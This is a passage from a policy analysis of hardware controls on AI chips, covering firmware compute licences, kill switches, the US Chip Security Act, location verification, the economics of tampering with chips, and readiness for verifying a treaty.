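
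The nearest published experiment is a Princeton student project, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), which described the circuits of a different off-switch in detail and tested them on two small GPU designs. The switch accepted genuine commands and rejected repeated ones. Forzani calculated that it would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area, so Petrie's estimate of half a millionth per block looks reasonable. But Forzani's switch is a single module with a stored secret key, and it acts only when it receives a command. An owner could keep using the chip by blocking the command, whereas Petrie's blocks would eventually stop working if no command arrived.

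AI companies have put more work into software that detects and stops misbehaving AI systems than into off-switches built into chips. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes several such software systems, but presents a chip that needs a licence only as a proposal. OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, has called for kill switches in the hardware itself, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*. Ho spoke in September 2025, the same month as Petrie's paper, but he was not endorsing its design.

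OpenAI now designs its own chips, so it could add security blocks without waiting for Nvidia. In June 2026 it announced Jalapeño, a chip it developed with Broadcom to run language models. According to OpenAI (2026), the project took nine months from design to production. There is no public sign that the chip contains security blocks.

Nvidia's decision would matter most, because it designs most AI chips. The company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects hardwired kill switches altogether, calling them "a permanent flaw beyond user control".

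## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over kill switches

The Chip Security Act is an American bill that would make exporters show that nobody has smuggled their advanced AI chips to countries such as China. It concerns the chips' location and contains no compute budget. But its drafters faced the same choice as supporters of compute budgets, between mechanisms that companies can use now and stronger ones that need more research. While Congress was considering the bill, Nvidia argued against kill switches, and its argument applies more directly to a compute budget than to a location check.

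Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 15 May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version. One of Huizenga's co-sponsors was Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. Ten days before the House introduction, Foster had said he wanted regulators to check that exported chips were where their export licences allowed, and to prevent chips without a proper licence from starting, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). The second aim is close to what Petrie's firmware does when it finds no valid licence. Reuters noted that preventing chips from starting would be technically more complex than checking their location, and the bill made only location checks compulsory.

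### From May 2025 to March 2026

The table compares the *Chip Security Act* as Huizenga introduced it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) with the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the later version. Deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law unless otherwise noted.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
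|---|---|---|
| Chip security mechanism | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism | The same, with examples that include periodic on-site audits and location checks over a network |
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | Within one year, a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted the chip |
| Reporting of diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
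| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Use of stronger mechanisms | Commerce "shall" require those it finds appropriate, within two years of the study | Commerce "may" require them, within two years of the study |

Both versions limit the first requirement to techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law and leave stronger mechanisms for later, much as CNAS proposed for compute budgets. If the bill became law in December 2026, the May 2025 version would require the stronger mechanisms by December 2029. The March 2026 version would extend the deadline to December 2030, and Commerce could decide not to require them at all.

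The new examples matter because Commerce could meet the first requirement with audits, without changing any chips. Audits need no signed firmware and work in data centres without an internet connection. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Random checks on a small share of an owner's chips are a strong deterrent only if the owner cannot prepare for them.

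The study also became narrower. The May 2025 bill required it to cover ways to verify a chip's workload and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. These were the parts of the bill closest to a compute budget. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in June 2026, mentions neither. It lists only protection against tampering and "any other method" that Commerce considers appropriate, so officials could still study workload checks.

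Both versions of the study are to include an estimate of what it would cost to tamper with chips at scale, which is still missing for the anti-tamper enclosures described earlier.

The June 2026 amendment also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. A compute budget would also hinder a chip's functions. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an earlier draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process. The June 2026 wording does not prohibit such features, and a separate clause leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact.

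### How a chip could prove where it is

The main technical option is to measure how quickly a chip answers a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but could make it seem closer only by forging the answer, which should require the chip's secret key.

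Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, told Reuters that such checks would show roughly which country a chip was in. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, could then concentrate on the chips that failed. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, objects that delay-based methods are complex and often cannot give a precise location. This imprecision matters less for export controls, which mostly depend on the country, though a chip close to a border would be hard to place.

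A chip that does not answer a location check is a bigger problem. CSIS points out that many data centres are offline, some deliberately, and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. A silent chip may therefore be in China or switched off in Virginia. Offline licensing handles silence better, because a chip that never contacts anyone eventually uses up its allowance and stops. Owners therefore have more to fear from a compute budget than from a location check, since a failed check leads to questions but a chip without a valid licence does no work.

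Location checks would be cheap compared with designing a leading AI chip, which costs more than $500 million. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million, and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 trusted servers would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million between 2026 and 2031, to pay for the equivalent of ten full-time staff.

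### Why the first deadline doubled

The sponsors do not seem to have explained why they replaced 180 days with a year. Rehman assumes that the chip industry pressed for the change, mainly through the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), but offers no evidence.

A House draft of the *Chip Security Act* dated 15 July 2025, two months after the bill's introduction, already changes "180 days" to "one year". It also adds the audits and the clause on kill switches, and specifies that Commerce need not require a hardware-based location check. These changes made the bill easier for chip companies to accept, so industry pressure is a plausible explanation for them.

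There was also a practical reason to extend the six-month deadline. CSIS called it a problem because major changes to a chip's design and manufacture usually take two to three years. This argument is weaker for a firmware check, which CSIS expects to be cheap. Under the June 2026 amendment, Commerce would consult the public and report to Congress within 210 days, publish draft rules within 270 days and issue the final rule within a year. The longer deadline therefore mainly gives officials time to write the rules, and they would need time to do the same for a compute budget.

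### The bill's position in December 2026

The committee passed the bill on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*. Its sponsors then tried to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In August 2025, Huizenga had drafted a similar amendment for the previous year's defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

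The negotiated text of the defence bill came out on 8 December. It includes the Chip Security Act and two other measures on chip exports, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the text would go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to both chambers for a final vote. As of 9 December, therefore, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but was not yet law.

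The deadlines in the final text may differ from those in the table. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes the provision only as new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The article also quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who said negotiators had softened one of the other measures, the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

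According to McGuire, the defence bill would also make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips. This addresses a gap in location checks, and compute budgets have a similar one. A chip in Singapore passes a location check whether its user is an American university or a Chinese military contractor renting it over the internet.

### Public doubts and a private assurance

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) opposed the bill on 3 March 2026, about three weeks before the committee vote. SIA president John Neuffer said in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that members could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He added that rushing to legislate unproven features could undermine trust in American chips worldwide.

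The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that the bill does not mandate a particular technology and that companies, rather than the government, would prove where their chips are. This is a fair answer to the complaint about on-chip mechanisms, at least for the version with audits. But Commerce could choose a network check, in which case the SIA's question about feasibility would matter. Six companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology also backed the bill, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. These companies know the subject, but they might gain business from the bill.

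Nvidia belongs to the SIA, but Foster says the company took a different position in private. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the proposed measures with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster acknowledged that they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

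Nvidia's later conduct supports the sponsor's memory of private conversations, which would be weak evidence by itself. On 30 November 2026, less than three weeks after the interview appeared, the company announced its compulsory location checks for foreign cloud companies. Google was already tracking its own AI chips in 2025, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Location checks are therefore feasible on connected chips with cooperative owners. The SIA's doubts remain reasonable for isolated data centres and for owners who try to cheat, and even the Office of Senator Cotton concedes that "no tool is foolproof".

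Nvidia announced related software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centres, and the same data could indicate which country a chip is in. Newsroom America reported that Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not discuss whether the software could prevent smuggling.

Fleet Intelligence appears to be optional, since Nvidia presented it as a tool for customers to use on their own machines. Owners of smuggled chips are therefore unlikely to install it. It can help an honest company account for its chips, but a regulator could not treat a missing report as proof of smuggling. Nvidia's November announcement removes the choice for foreign cloud companies, at least for location checks.

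### China's questions about the H20

The H20 is a less powerful data-centre chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The Trump administration restricted its sale, then reversed the decision in July 2025. Within weeks, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal protections.

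The regulator also demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. CSIS reports that the regulator relied on claims from American experts that the chips could reveal a user's location or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any backdoor, and there is no public evidence of one.

Foster said in May 2025 that much of the technology for tracking was already built into Nvidia's chips, and supporters of firmware budgets also rely on features the chips already have. If those features exist, firmware controls could arrive quickly, but the dispute showed that foreign governments would also have reason to suspect that the United States could use the same features secretly.

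### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, a former US government cybersecurity official, responded in a company blog post in August 2025, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The post was addressed to China and to American policymakers, some of whom had proposed hardware controls that could disable a chip remotely, in Nvidia's words, "without user knowledge and consent".

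Reber argued that such a control would itself be a security flaw. Someone other than its intended operator might learn how to use it, and a single control that can disable many chips is an attractive target. The consequences could be serious because Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as in data centres. 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Reber compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He preferred several layers of protection, independent testing and features that users control.

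His example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency backed in the 1990s. It would have put encryption into consumer devices while giving the government access to the keys. CSIS says that European and Asian companies responded by advertising alternatives that protected privacy and sovereignty, and that American companies lost sales. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a compute budget does not need access to the data on the chip, unlike the Clipper chip, which threatened the secrecy of people's messages.

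Nvidia also had a commercial interest in reassuring its customers, but that does not make the argument wrong. Much of it matches concerns that designers of compute budgets have raised. Petrie, for instance, worries about single points of failure and stolen signing keys.

### A published licence and a secret switch

Reber's objection is strongest against a secret control, and a licence scheme can be public. The manufacturer could publish the licence checker's code, the licence format and the renewal conditions. The buyer would know before paying that the chip needed licences, and could see how much of the allowance was left. Only the signing key would have to stay secret for the scheme to be secure. Intel sold processors on similarly open terms through On Demand.

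Offline licensing also gives an intruder no remote "off" command to send, because the regulator can only decline to sign the next licence. With Petrie's sample licence, a chip would keep running for up to 6.8 days after the regulator refused to renew it. If the scheme followed the June 2026 amendment, which covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, it would also exempt many of the devices on Nvidia's list.

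Publication answers only part of the objection. Whoever signs the licences still has power over the chips' owner, and 6.8 days is little time to replace a data centre. An owner in a country that quarrels with the United States may care more about who controls the switch than about whether it is secret. Requiring several governments to sign each licence would reduce that fear, but a company that had bought chips under American export rules would probably have no vote.

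Consent is also a matter of degree. A customer who reads the terms and buys the chip has agreed to them, though the agreement means less if no other supplier has a comparable product. A customer who bought a chip before the scheme existed had not agreed to it. If Nvidia sent that customer an update that could stop the chip, the company would come close to doing what Reber said it would not do, even if the release notes fully described the change.

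### Consent takes longer than code

American law can compel Nvidia to sign a firmware limit, but a foreign company that already has the chips may refuse to install it, despite inducements such as Petrie's warranty conditions. The June 2026 amendment avoids part of this problem by applying its requirements when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad. Owners who keep their chips would not have to do anything, so the rule would cover existing chips only gradually. It would not apply to chips in the United States.

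Buyers who distrust a control can also look for other chips. CSIS expects suppliers in Europe and Israel to benefit if American chips become associated with surveillance, and says China has used earlier export controls to justify investing in its own chipmakers, such as Biren and Moore Threads. It cites the example of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly because of US control over its software. But cost was another reason, and CSIS doesn't estimate lost chip sales. A company that needs the fastest chips for training may have few alternatives and accept a control it dislikes.

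Even a small loss of trust could cost Nvidia far more than the engineering. The company earned $17 billion in China in the financial year that ended in January 2025. If distrust reduced sales in a market of that size by 1%, Nvidia would lose $170 million a year, more than 12 times CSIS's highest estimate for the location firmware and a year of servers combined. The June 2026 amendment addresses this risk with a waiver. Commerce could suspend the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

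Buyers' reactions may depend on who imposes the control. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies have good commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but argues that a government mandate would make buyers suspect growing American control over the technology. Nvidia's location-check requirement for foreign cloud companies will test this. If customers accept it, that would suggest they object mainly to the US government's involvement. The test is imperfect because Nvidia announced the requirement while Congress was negotiating the bill, so customers may see the government's influence anyway.

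Little of the delay in this timetable comes from engineering. Foster said in May 2025 that the technology for location checks was readily available. If the bill becomes law in December 2026 and Commerce takes the full year allowed in the June 2026 amendment, the first requirement will take effect in December 2027, 31 months after Huizenga introduced the bill. A compute budget would impose more on owners, and Petrie's estimate of 12 months for firmware does not include time for such a long legislative process. Nvidia's November announcement suggests that a willing manufacturer could move much faster, but Nvidia has publicly rejected the kind of control a budget would need.

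Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Newsroom America. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. This would revive the second aim he described in May 2025. The private assurance he reports from Nvidia concerned the tracking measures in the Chip Security Act, so it does not show whether the company would help build chips that will not run without a licence.

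## Speed and resistance compared across the cases

If Congress required licences for advanced GPUs, as Foster plans to propose in 2027, officials would have to choose an enforcement mechanism. The table lists the candidates and precedents. Its entries for attackers are judgements based on published evidence, because nobody has publicly tested firmware licences, FlexHEGs or embedded off-switches against a determined opponent.

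| Case | Time to first use | Reaches legacy stock? | Strongest attacker it plausibly stops | What it can count | Can the maker repair it after sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Unknown; the first sale came a week after the announcement | No | A casual miner, for some months | Nothing; it recognised one algorithm | Only if owners install the new driver |
| Intel On Demand | At least 15 months | No | Unknown, since few people had a reason to attack it | Use of optional accelerators | Probably not the checking logic, which is in the silicon |
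| Firmware licences | 12 months at best | Yes, if owners install the update | A company that will not open its chips | Clock cycles on one chip | Yes, if owners install the fix |
| Security features of Nvidia's H100 | In use now | Already present in Hopper and Blackwell chips | An intruder who works through software | Operations and traffic, on counters that the user can reset | Firmware yes, read-only memory no |
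| Level 4 security modules | In use now; 18 months to four years for similar protection on AI chips | No | Well-funded criminals; states unknown | Nothing by themselves | Yes, but the certificate does not cover the new version |
| FlexHEG | Two to four years for a retrofit | Possibly, by retrofit | A well-funded group, or a state that fears detection | Operations behind one model, across many chips | Yes, by signed update |
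| Embedded off-switches | Several years, since they need a new chip | No | On paper, a secret project with $1 billion | Each block's own work | No |
| Location checks under the Chip Security Act | About a year after the bill becomes law | When a chip is exported or changes hands abroad | A smuggler who cannot forge the chip's reply | Nothing; they show the country | Yes |

Among the mechanisms not yet in use, only firmware licences and location checks could start within about a year, and neither is well protected against an owner willing to open the chip. Only a FlexHEG could limit the compute used to train a single model. A regulator who wanted to cap training runs would therefore have to wait for the FlexHEG, one of the least finished designs in the table, or accept a limit on each chip instead.

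### The growing stock of unprotected chips

The number of chips that new hardware would miss depends on how fast the stock grows. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the cumulative stock (everything sold so far) eventually grows at the same rate, and it seems to be close to that point already. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth of total computing capacity at 2.6-fold.

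The next table assumes that the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and that no chips retire. It sets the stock at 1 on the day a government decides to require protected hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips either, because recent sales are so large that older chips make little difference to the total.

| Years after the decision | Total stock | Unprotected, if hardware ships after two years | Unprotected, if hardware ships after four years |
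|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |
| 2 | 6.25 | 6.25 (100%) | 6.25 (100%) |
| 4 | 39 | 6.25 (16%) | 39 (100%) |
| 6 | 244 | 6.25 (2.6%) | 39 (16%) |

If the new hardware takes two years to ship, unprotected chips fall to 16% of all capacity two years after it ships, but their number stays the same. If it takes four years, unprotected chips grow to 39 times the initial stock before their share begins to fall.

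Whether 16% is reassuring depends on the purpose of the limit. If a government mainly wants to stop outsiders from keeping pace with the leading developers, the share is the right measure, because old chips become a small part of what the leaders use. Petrie and Aarne reasoned this way when they estimated that protected chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to take over.

A treaty with a fixed threshold, by contrast, could be broken with a small share of the unprotected chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, counting each chip as the number of H100s with the same peak speed. The stock is larger now, but starting from 15 million, a two-year lead would leave about 94 million H100-equivalents unprotected. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 29 days takes about 100,000 H100s, or 0.1% of them. The unprotected chips would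 also become more dangerous each year, because better algorithms would let them train more capable models.

Retiring unprotected chips would help somewhat. If 20% of them left service each year after the new hardware shipped, four times the initial stock would still be running two years later. Some of the chips a large company retires would presumably go to another owner.

Faster growth leaves more computing capacity unprotected, but that capacity's share of the total then falls faster. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, gives an older estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022. At that rate, a two-year lead leaves 10.9 times the initial stock unprotected, but that stock makes up only 9% of total capacity two years later. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, only 2.25 times the initial stock would be unprotected, but it would still make up 44% of capacity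 two years later. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

### What firmware adds in the meantime

Suppose that firmware licences are ready one year after the decision, as in Petrie's best case, and that manufacturers load them at the factory from then on. By then the stock has grown to 2.5 units, and only those units depend on owners agreeing to an update. The following table shows how much capacity would have neither firmware licences nor protected hardware on the day the new hardware first ships.

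| Share of older capacity that owners update | No limit, if hardware ships after two years | No limit, if hardware ships after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 (40% of all capacity) | 2.5 (6.4%) |
| 50% | 1.25 (20%) | 1.25 (3.2%) |
| 72% | 0.7 (11%) | 0.7 (1.8%) |
| 90% | 0.25 (4%) | 0.25 (0.6%) |

Even if no owner agreed to update a chip, firmware loaded at the factory would cover 60% of the capacity sold before tamper-resistant hardware arrived if that hardware took two years, and 94% if it took four. Firmware is therefore more useful the longer the hardware takes. This makes Petrie's proposal look better than a discussion of legacy stock alone would suggest, because updating chips already sold is the hardest part to enforce and, after a few years of growth, covers the smallest part of the stock.

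The 72% row shows the uptake that American law might achieve. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If Congress required every owner in the country to update, and nobody abroad updated, uptake would be about 72%. The remaining 0.7 units would equal 10.5 million H100s if the initial stock were 15 million.

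Even 90% uptake would leave 3.75 million H100-equivalents without a compute limit, probably including any smuggled chips. That many chips would be enough for 37 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

The calculation also assumes that all the large manufacturers take part. Epoch AI's count includes chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei as well as Nvidia. Google's chips are now too numerous to treat as a minor exception. Broadcom, which makes them with Google, shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Each company would have to write its own firmware, and Huawei has no reason to follow an American rule.

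A larger problem is that firmware coverage can end suddenly. Suppose the licences start after one year and last as long as Nvidia's mining limiter did, a little over 14 months. They would fail about two months after the first protected hardware shipped, when older chips would still make up 86% of all capacity. The firmware would have to hold for three years to last until that share fell to 16%.

### When tampering pays

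How long a limit holds depends partly on what an attacker gains by removing it. Tampering pays when

F/N + m < v

where F is the cost of developing the attack, N is the number of chips, m is the cost of applying the attack to each chip, and v is the cost of obtaining the same computing power from another source. That source might be older chips without a limit, or a rented cluster. All the figures in the table are illustrative, and v is $20,000.

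| Attack | F | m | Cost per chip for 100 chips | Cost per chip for 100,000 chips | Smallest fleet for which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware flaw | $5 million | $10 | $50,010 | $60 | 251 chips |
| Firmware flaw found with AI | $100,000 | $10 | $1,010 | $11 | 6 chips |
| Physical attack on a chip without sensors | $1 million | $500 | $10,500 | $510 | 52 chips |
| Attack on a weak enclosure | $50 million | $12,000 | $512,000 | $12,500 | 6,251 chips |
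| Attack on a strong enclosure | $50 million | $25,000 | $525,000 | $25,500 | None |

A high fixed cost of developing an attack deters people with a few chips, but the training runs that worry regulators use very large fleets, so the fixed cost per chip is close to zero. With firmware, the added cost of attacking each chip is also low, because the same attack can be repeated across many chips. Anti-tamper hardware is supposed to raise that added cost, and once it exceeds the value of tampering with a chip, tampering is unprofitable for a fleet of any size.

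Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which a freely downloadable AI model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that the developers had published but that had not yet reached users. The researchers could not repeat the result on Chrome, and GPU firmware is probably harder to study than either browser. But the owner of a chip with a compute budget can refuse to install fixes, so every fix the manufacturer published might help the owner exploit the old version.

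The $8 attack on a mining card shows how small m can be on hardware without sensors. Ammann and Dalrymple likewise say there are many cheap ways to tamper when security does not extend into the hardware.

An enclosure can have a high m even if breaking into it is not very expensive, provided that failed attempts destroy the chip. Suppose that each attempt costs $5,000 in labour and equipment, that a ruined chip costs $30,000 to replace, and that attempts succeed with probability p. The average cost of each unlocked chip is then

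m = ($5,000 + (1 − p) × $30,000) / p

At a 90% success rate, m is about $8,900 and tampering can be profitable if the fleet is large enough. At 50%, m is $40,000. The break-even rate is 70%, so with these figures an enclosure has to ruin only about three in ten of the chips that people attack, which is less than "tamper-proof" suggests. However, nobody has published success rates for an AI chip in an enclosure, and an attacker would improve with practice.

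The analysis so far has held v fixed, but v depends on the stock of unprotected chips. If millions of older chips are for sale, v is low and few people will bother to attack the new ones. The enclosure would then go unbreached, but the owners it was meant to restrain would train their models on older hardware. A regulator needs a high m on the protected chips and a high v everywhere else, which brings back the coverage problem. Remote access also lowers v, since renting an H100-equivalent at, say, $2 an hour costs $17,520 for a year.

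An ordinary company that could obtain a licence can apply for one instead of tampering, so v might be a day's paperwork. Ansari therefore asks only that circumvention cost commercial and non-state attackers more than compliance. Firmware may meet that standard for most companies as long as the regulator approves their applications quickly, but it would no longer do so for any company whose application was refused.

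A state that cannot buy advanced chips openly is at the opposite extreme, and may value the computing power at $200,000 a chip or at whatever its government is prepared to spend. At $200,000 a chip, unlocking 100,000 chips protected by the strong enclosure in the table would cost $2.55 billion and leave the state $17.45 billion better off. No plausible enclosure would raise m enough to make this unprofitable, but a severe penalty for being caught might. If inspectors had a 99% chance of finding the tampering, the penalty would have to be equivalent to a loss of more than about $17.6 billion. If they had a 10% chance, it would have to be equivalent to more than $174 billion.

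### Firmware, then seals, then stronger hardware

The growth figures favour starting early, although the attack costs are a reason to wait for better hardware. Under the staged plan that CNAS published in January 2024, controls would start with firmware and move to more resistant hardware later. The first stage would use firmware licences tied to the terms of the export permission, which CNAS described as an additional precaution for exports already planned to places with a high risk of diversion. Tamper-evident devices would follow for places that inspectors could visit occasionally, and full tamper-proofing in later generations would reduce the need for inspection.

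The plan also includes a test for moving chips from easy settings to hard ones. The Commerce Department would license exports to different regions based on the chip's security features, and another government agency would organise attacks by friendly experts and pay rewards for the flaws they found. CNAS suggested starting with a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of chips already on sale. A regulator could benefit from the chips before their protection was complete, as long as it did not rely on them in settings they had not been tested for.

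CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to secure the hardware adequately, and gave no separate figures for tamper evidence and tamper-proofing. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the unprotected stock would reach about four times its initial size after 18 months and 39 times after four years. Delay before the work begins has the same effect. In the nearly three years since CNAS published its plan, growth at that rate would have multiplied the stock about 14-fold.

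One objection to weak early controls is that they could give governments false assurance. For example, 100,000 chips might be bound for a risky destination with a firmware-enforced compute budget that has a 30% chance of failing while the chips are useful. The budget cuts the expected number of uncontrolled chips from 100,000 to 30,000 if the government would have allowed the sale anyway, but raises it from zero to 30,000 if the government would otherwise have blocked the sale.

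CNAS's description of the firmware stage fits the first situation. But CNAS also recommends that the Commerce Department give chip companies better access to export markets if they add security features, including easier approval for lower-risk customers in China. That could turn an extra precaution into a reason to export. Officials can manage this danger if they wait for test results before relaxing export controls, but companies that had already paid for the features would pressure them.

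Ansari also warns that a law relying on mechanisms still in research would be unenforceable and would damage the regulator's credibility, and wants governments to fund the research first. This is a good argument against a deadline for FlexHEGs, but a weaker one against a firmware trial, which costs little and would show whether the scheme works.

Early deployment might also give attackers practice. If the firmware and the later hardware use the same licence format, as Petrie wants, a weakness in one licence checker may also appear in the next. People who had made money from unlocking the firmware would already have the staff and equipment to attack the hardware.

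Practice mostly lowers F in the formula. Halving F to $25 million would reduce the smallest profitable fleet from 6,251 chips to 3,126 with the weak enclosure in the table, but would make no difference with the strong one, because m alone exceeds v. Practice on firmware also teaches an attacker little about getting past a sensor mesh without setting it off. Attackers already have millions of H100s to practise on, whether or not any government adds a licence. The objection is a reason to have outsiders attack the licence checker before release, and perhaps to write a new checker for the hardware, but it does not seem to justify waiting.

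Losing buyers could do more lasting damage. Suppose hardware ships after two years, and from then on 10% of new capacity goes to customers who choose chips without any limit. Two years later, the unprotected share would be 24% instead of 16%. Two years after that, it would be 12% instead of 2.6%, and most of the unprotected chips would have been sold after the hardware shipped. The share would never fall below 10%, however good the protection on the other chips became.

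CNAS would answer that broad export bans also drive buyers away, and that a chip with a licence is better for a customer than no chip. This is persuasive for buyers in places the United States would otherwise refuse to supply, but not for those who can buy unrestricted chips today. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip development, while lax ones allow continual evasion. The staged plan limits the harm by starting with a few destinations, but it therefore covers few chips.

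### Which mechanisms are ready for a treaty

A treaty has to deal with states that can make or buy other chips, and Ansari finds the widest gap here between what governments want and what engineers have built. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for readiness on a four-point scale.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection; coarse monitoring of power use; export controls |
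| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries; location checks by software; attestation based on current commercial features |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering; FlexHEG; hardware off-switches; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear path to a product | Cryptographic approval of each training run by several parties |

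Ansari names six mechanisms as the core of a system for verifying a treaty. Four still require research: on-chip metering, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches and proof of training (cryptographic evidence of how a developer produced a model). The other two, physical inspection and control of the chipmaking supply chain, are available now or nearly so.

The finding that treaties most need the least mature mechanisms is therefore right about devices that count or stop computation, but too pessimistic about ways to find and visit chips. Inspection still has a limit, though. Ansari cites a framework for AI audits whose most demanding level combines short-notice visits with destructive testing of sample chips, a level its authors do not think is feasible yet.

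Ansari based the ratings on a personal reading of the public literature, without an expert panel, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Secret work by governments or chip companies could be further ahead. The rating for on-chip metering also covers three quite different designs: embedded blocks, a FlexHEG, and counters already on the chip. It is therefore a poor guide to how soon a firmware budget could use the existing counters.

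Ansari also worries about a deadline, because governments can require features on nearly all advanced chips only while a handful of companies make them. In Ansari's pessimistic case, this leverage erodes by about 2032, as more countries build factories and developers learn to train models across scattered computers. In the optimistic case, it lasts until about 2036. If work on protected hardware began in December 2026, took as long as CNAS estimates, and was followed by four years for the chips to spread, the process would end between mid-2032 and late 2034. That is before the optimistic deadline, but at best around the same time as the pessimistic one.

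Protected chips may need less than the four years allowed for them to spread. At 2.5-fold annual growth, they would make up 84% of capacity after two years and 97% after four. But a faster spread depends on continued heavy buying from manufacturers that include the protection, and Ansari expects that the leverage to insist on it will weaken.

### Evidence of tampering as the standard for states

Ansari's standard for attacks by states is that they should leave evidence, such as a mark on the chip or a discrepancy in a register of chips. The costs of attack support this standard, because no enclosure is likely to make tampering too expensive for a state that badly wants the computing power. Deterrence therefore has to come from a penalty, which requires detecting the attack.

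Inspectors would also have to know which chips exist, because they could not check the seals on unregistered ones. CNAS says on-chip mechanisms would need a way to track who owns data-centre chips, with inspections where required. Ansari points out that chips, unlike nuclear material, are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them with passive instruments. Counting chips from the factory onwards therefore matters more than it does for uranium.

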